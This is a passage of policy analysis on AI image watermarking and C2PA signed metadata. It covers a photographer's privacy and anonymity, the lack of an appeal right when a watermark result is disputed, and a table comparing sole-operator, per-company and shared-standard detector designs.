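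Signed metadata could show what the AI tool changed. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where edits occurred and, when possible, include small images of earlier versions. The location of the edits would support the photographer, but an image of the original would expose the faces she had hidden. The laboratory could examine the original privately and report only that the officer and the baton were unchanged. Young and colleagues also suggest giving forensic investigators access to weaker evidence that could mislead the public. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats a conflict between the watermark and the signed history as a concrete reason for a reviewer to investigate.

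The metadata could also identify the photographer. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a WITNESS scenario in which a filmmaker gives her name, email address and country while installing editing software, and later wants to send footage to reporters anonymously. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) discusses ways to sign content under a pseudonym or anonymously. Perry and Scouten describe a proposal to create a separate key for each picture, so that a photographer could prove she made one picture without revealing which others were hers.

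Even so, the three-layer proposal wouldn't by itself give her an appeal. It provides for audits of watermarking systems, including after failures, but not for a retest whenever someone disputes a result. Lawmakers would have to add that right, decide who pays and set a deadline. They would also need to ensure that disputed pictures stayed available during the retest, because a laboratory's report would be of little use if it arrived two weeks after platforms had removed the picture. If the photographer distrusted laboratories in her own country, mutual recognition could let her use one abroad.

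| | Sole operator | Separate company detectors | Shared standard with independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Can afford expert protection, but one break-in may affect every company's marks | A stolen key affects one company's marks, but some companies may protect theirs badly | Keys stay separate and audits can find weak companies, but a flaw in the shared tests may go unnoticed everywhere |
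| Exposure to capture | A government needs to influence only one organisation | A government can put pressure on the company whose mark is in dispute | A false result is harder to sustain if a laboratory abroad can repeat the test, but governments may influence the rules |
| Compatibility | One place to check every participating company's content | People may have to try many detectors | Results have a common format, and a shared website can connect the detectors |
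| Means of appeal | To the operator, unless the law provides an outside review | To the company that produced the result | To an accredited laboratory, if the law gives individuals that right |
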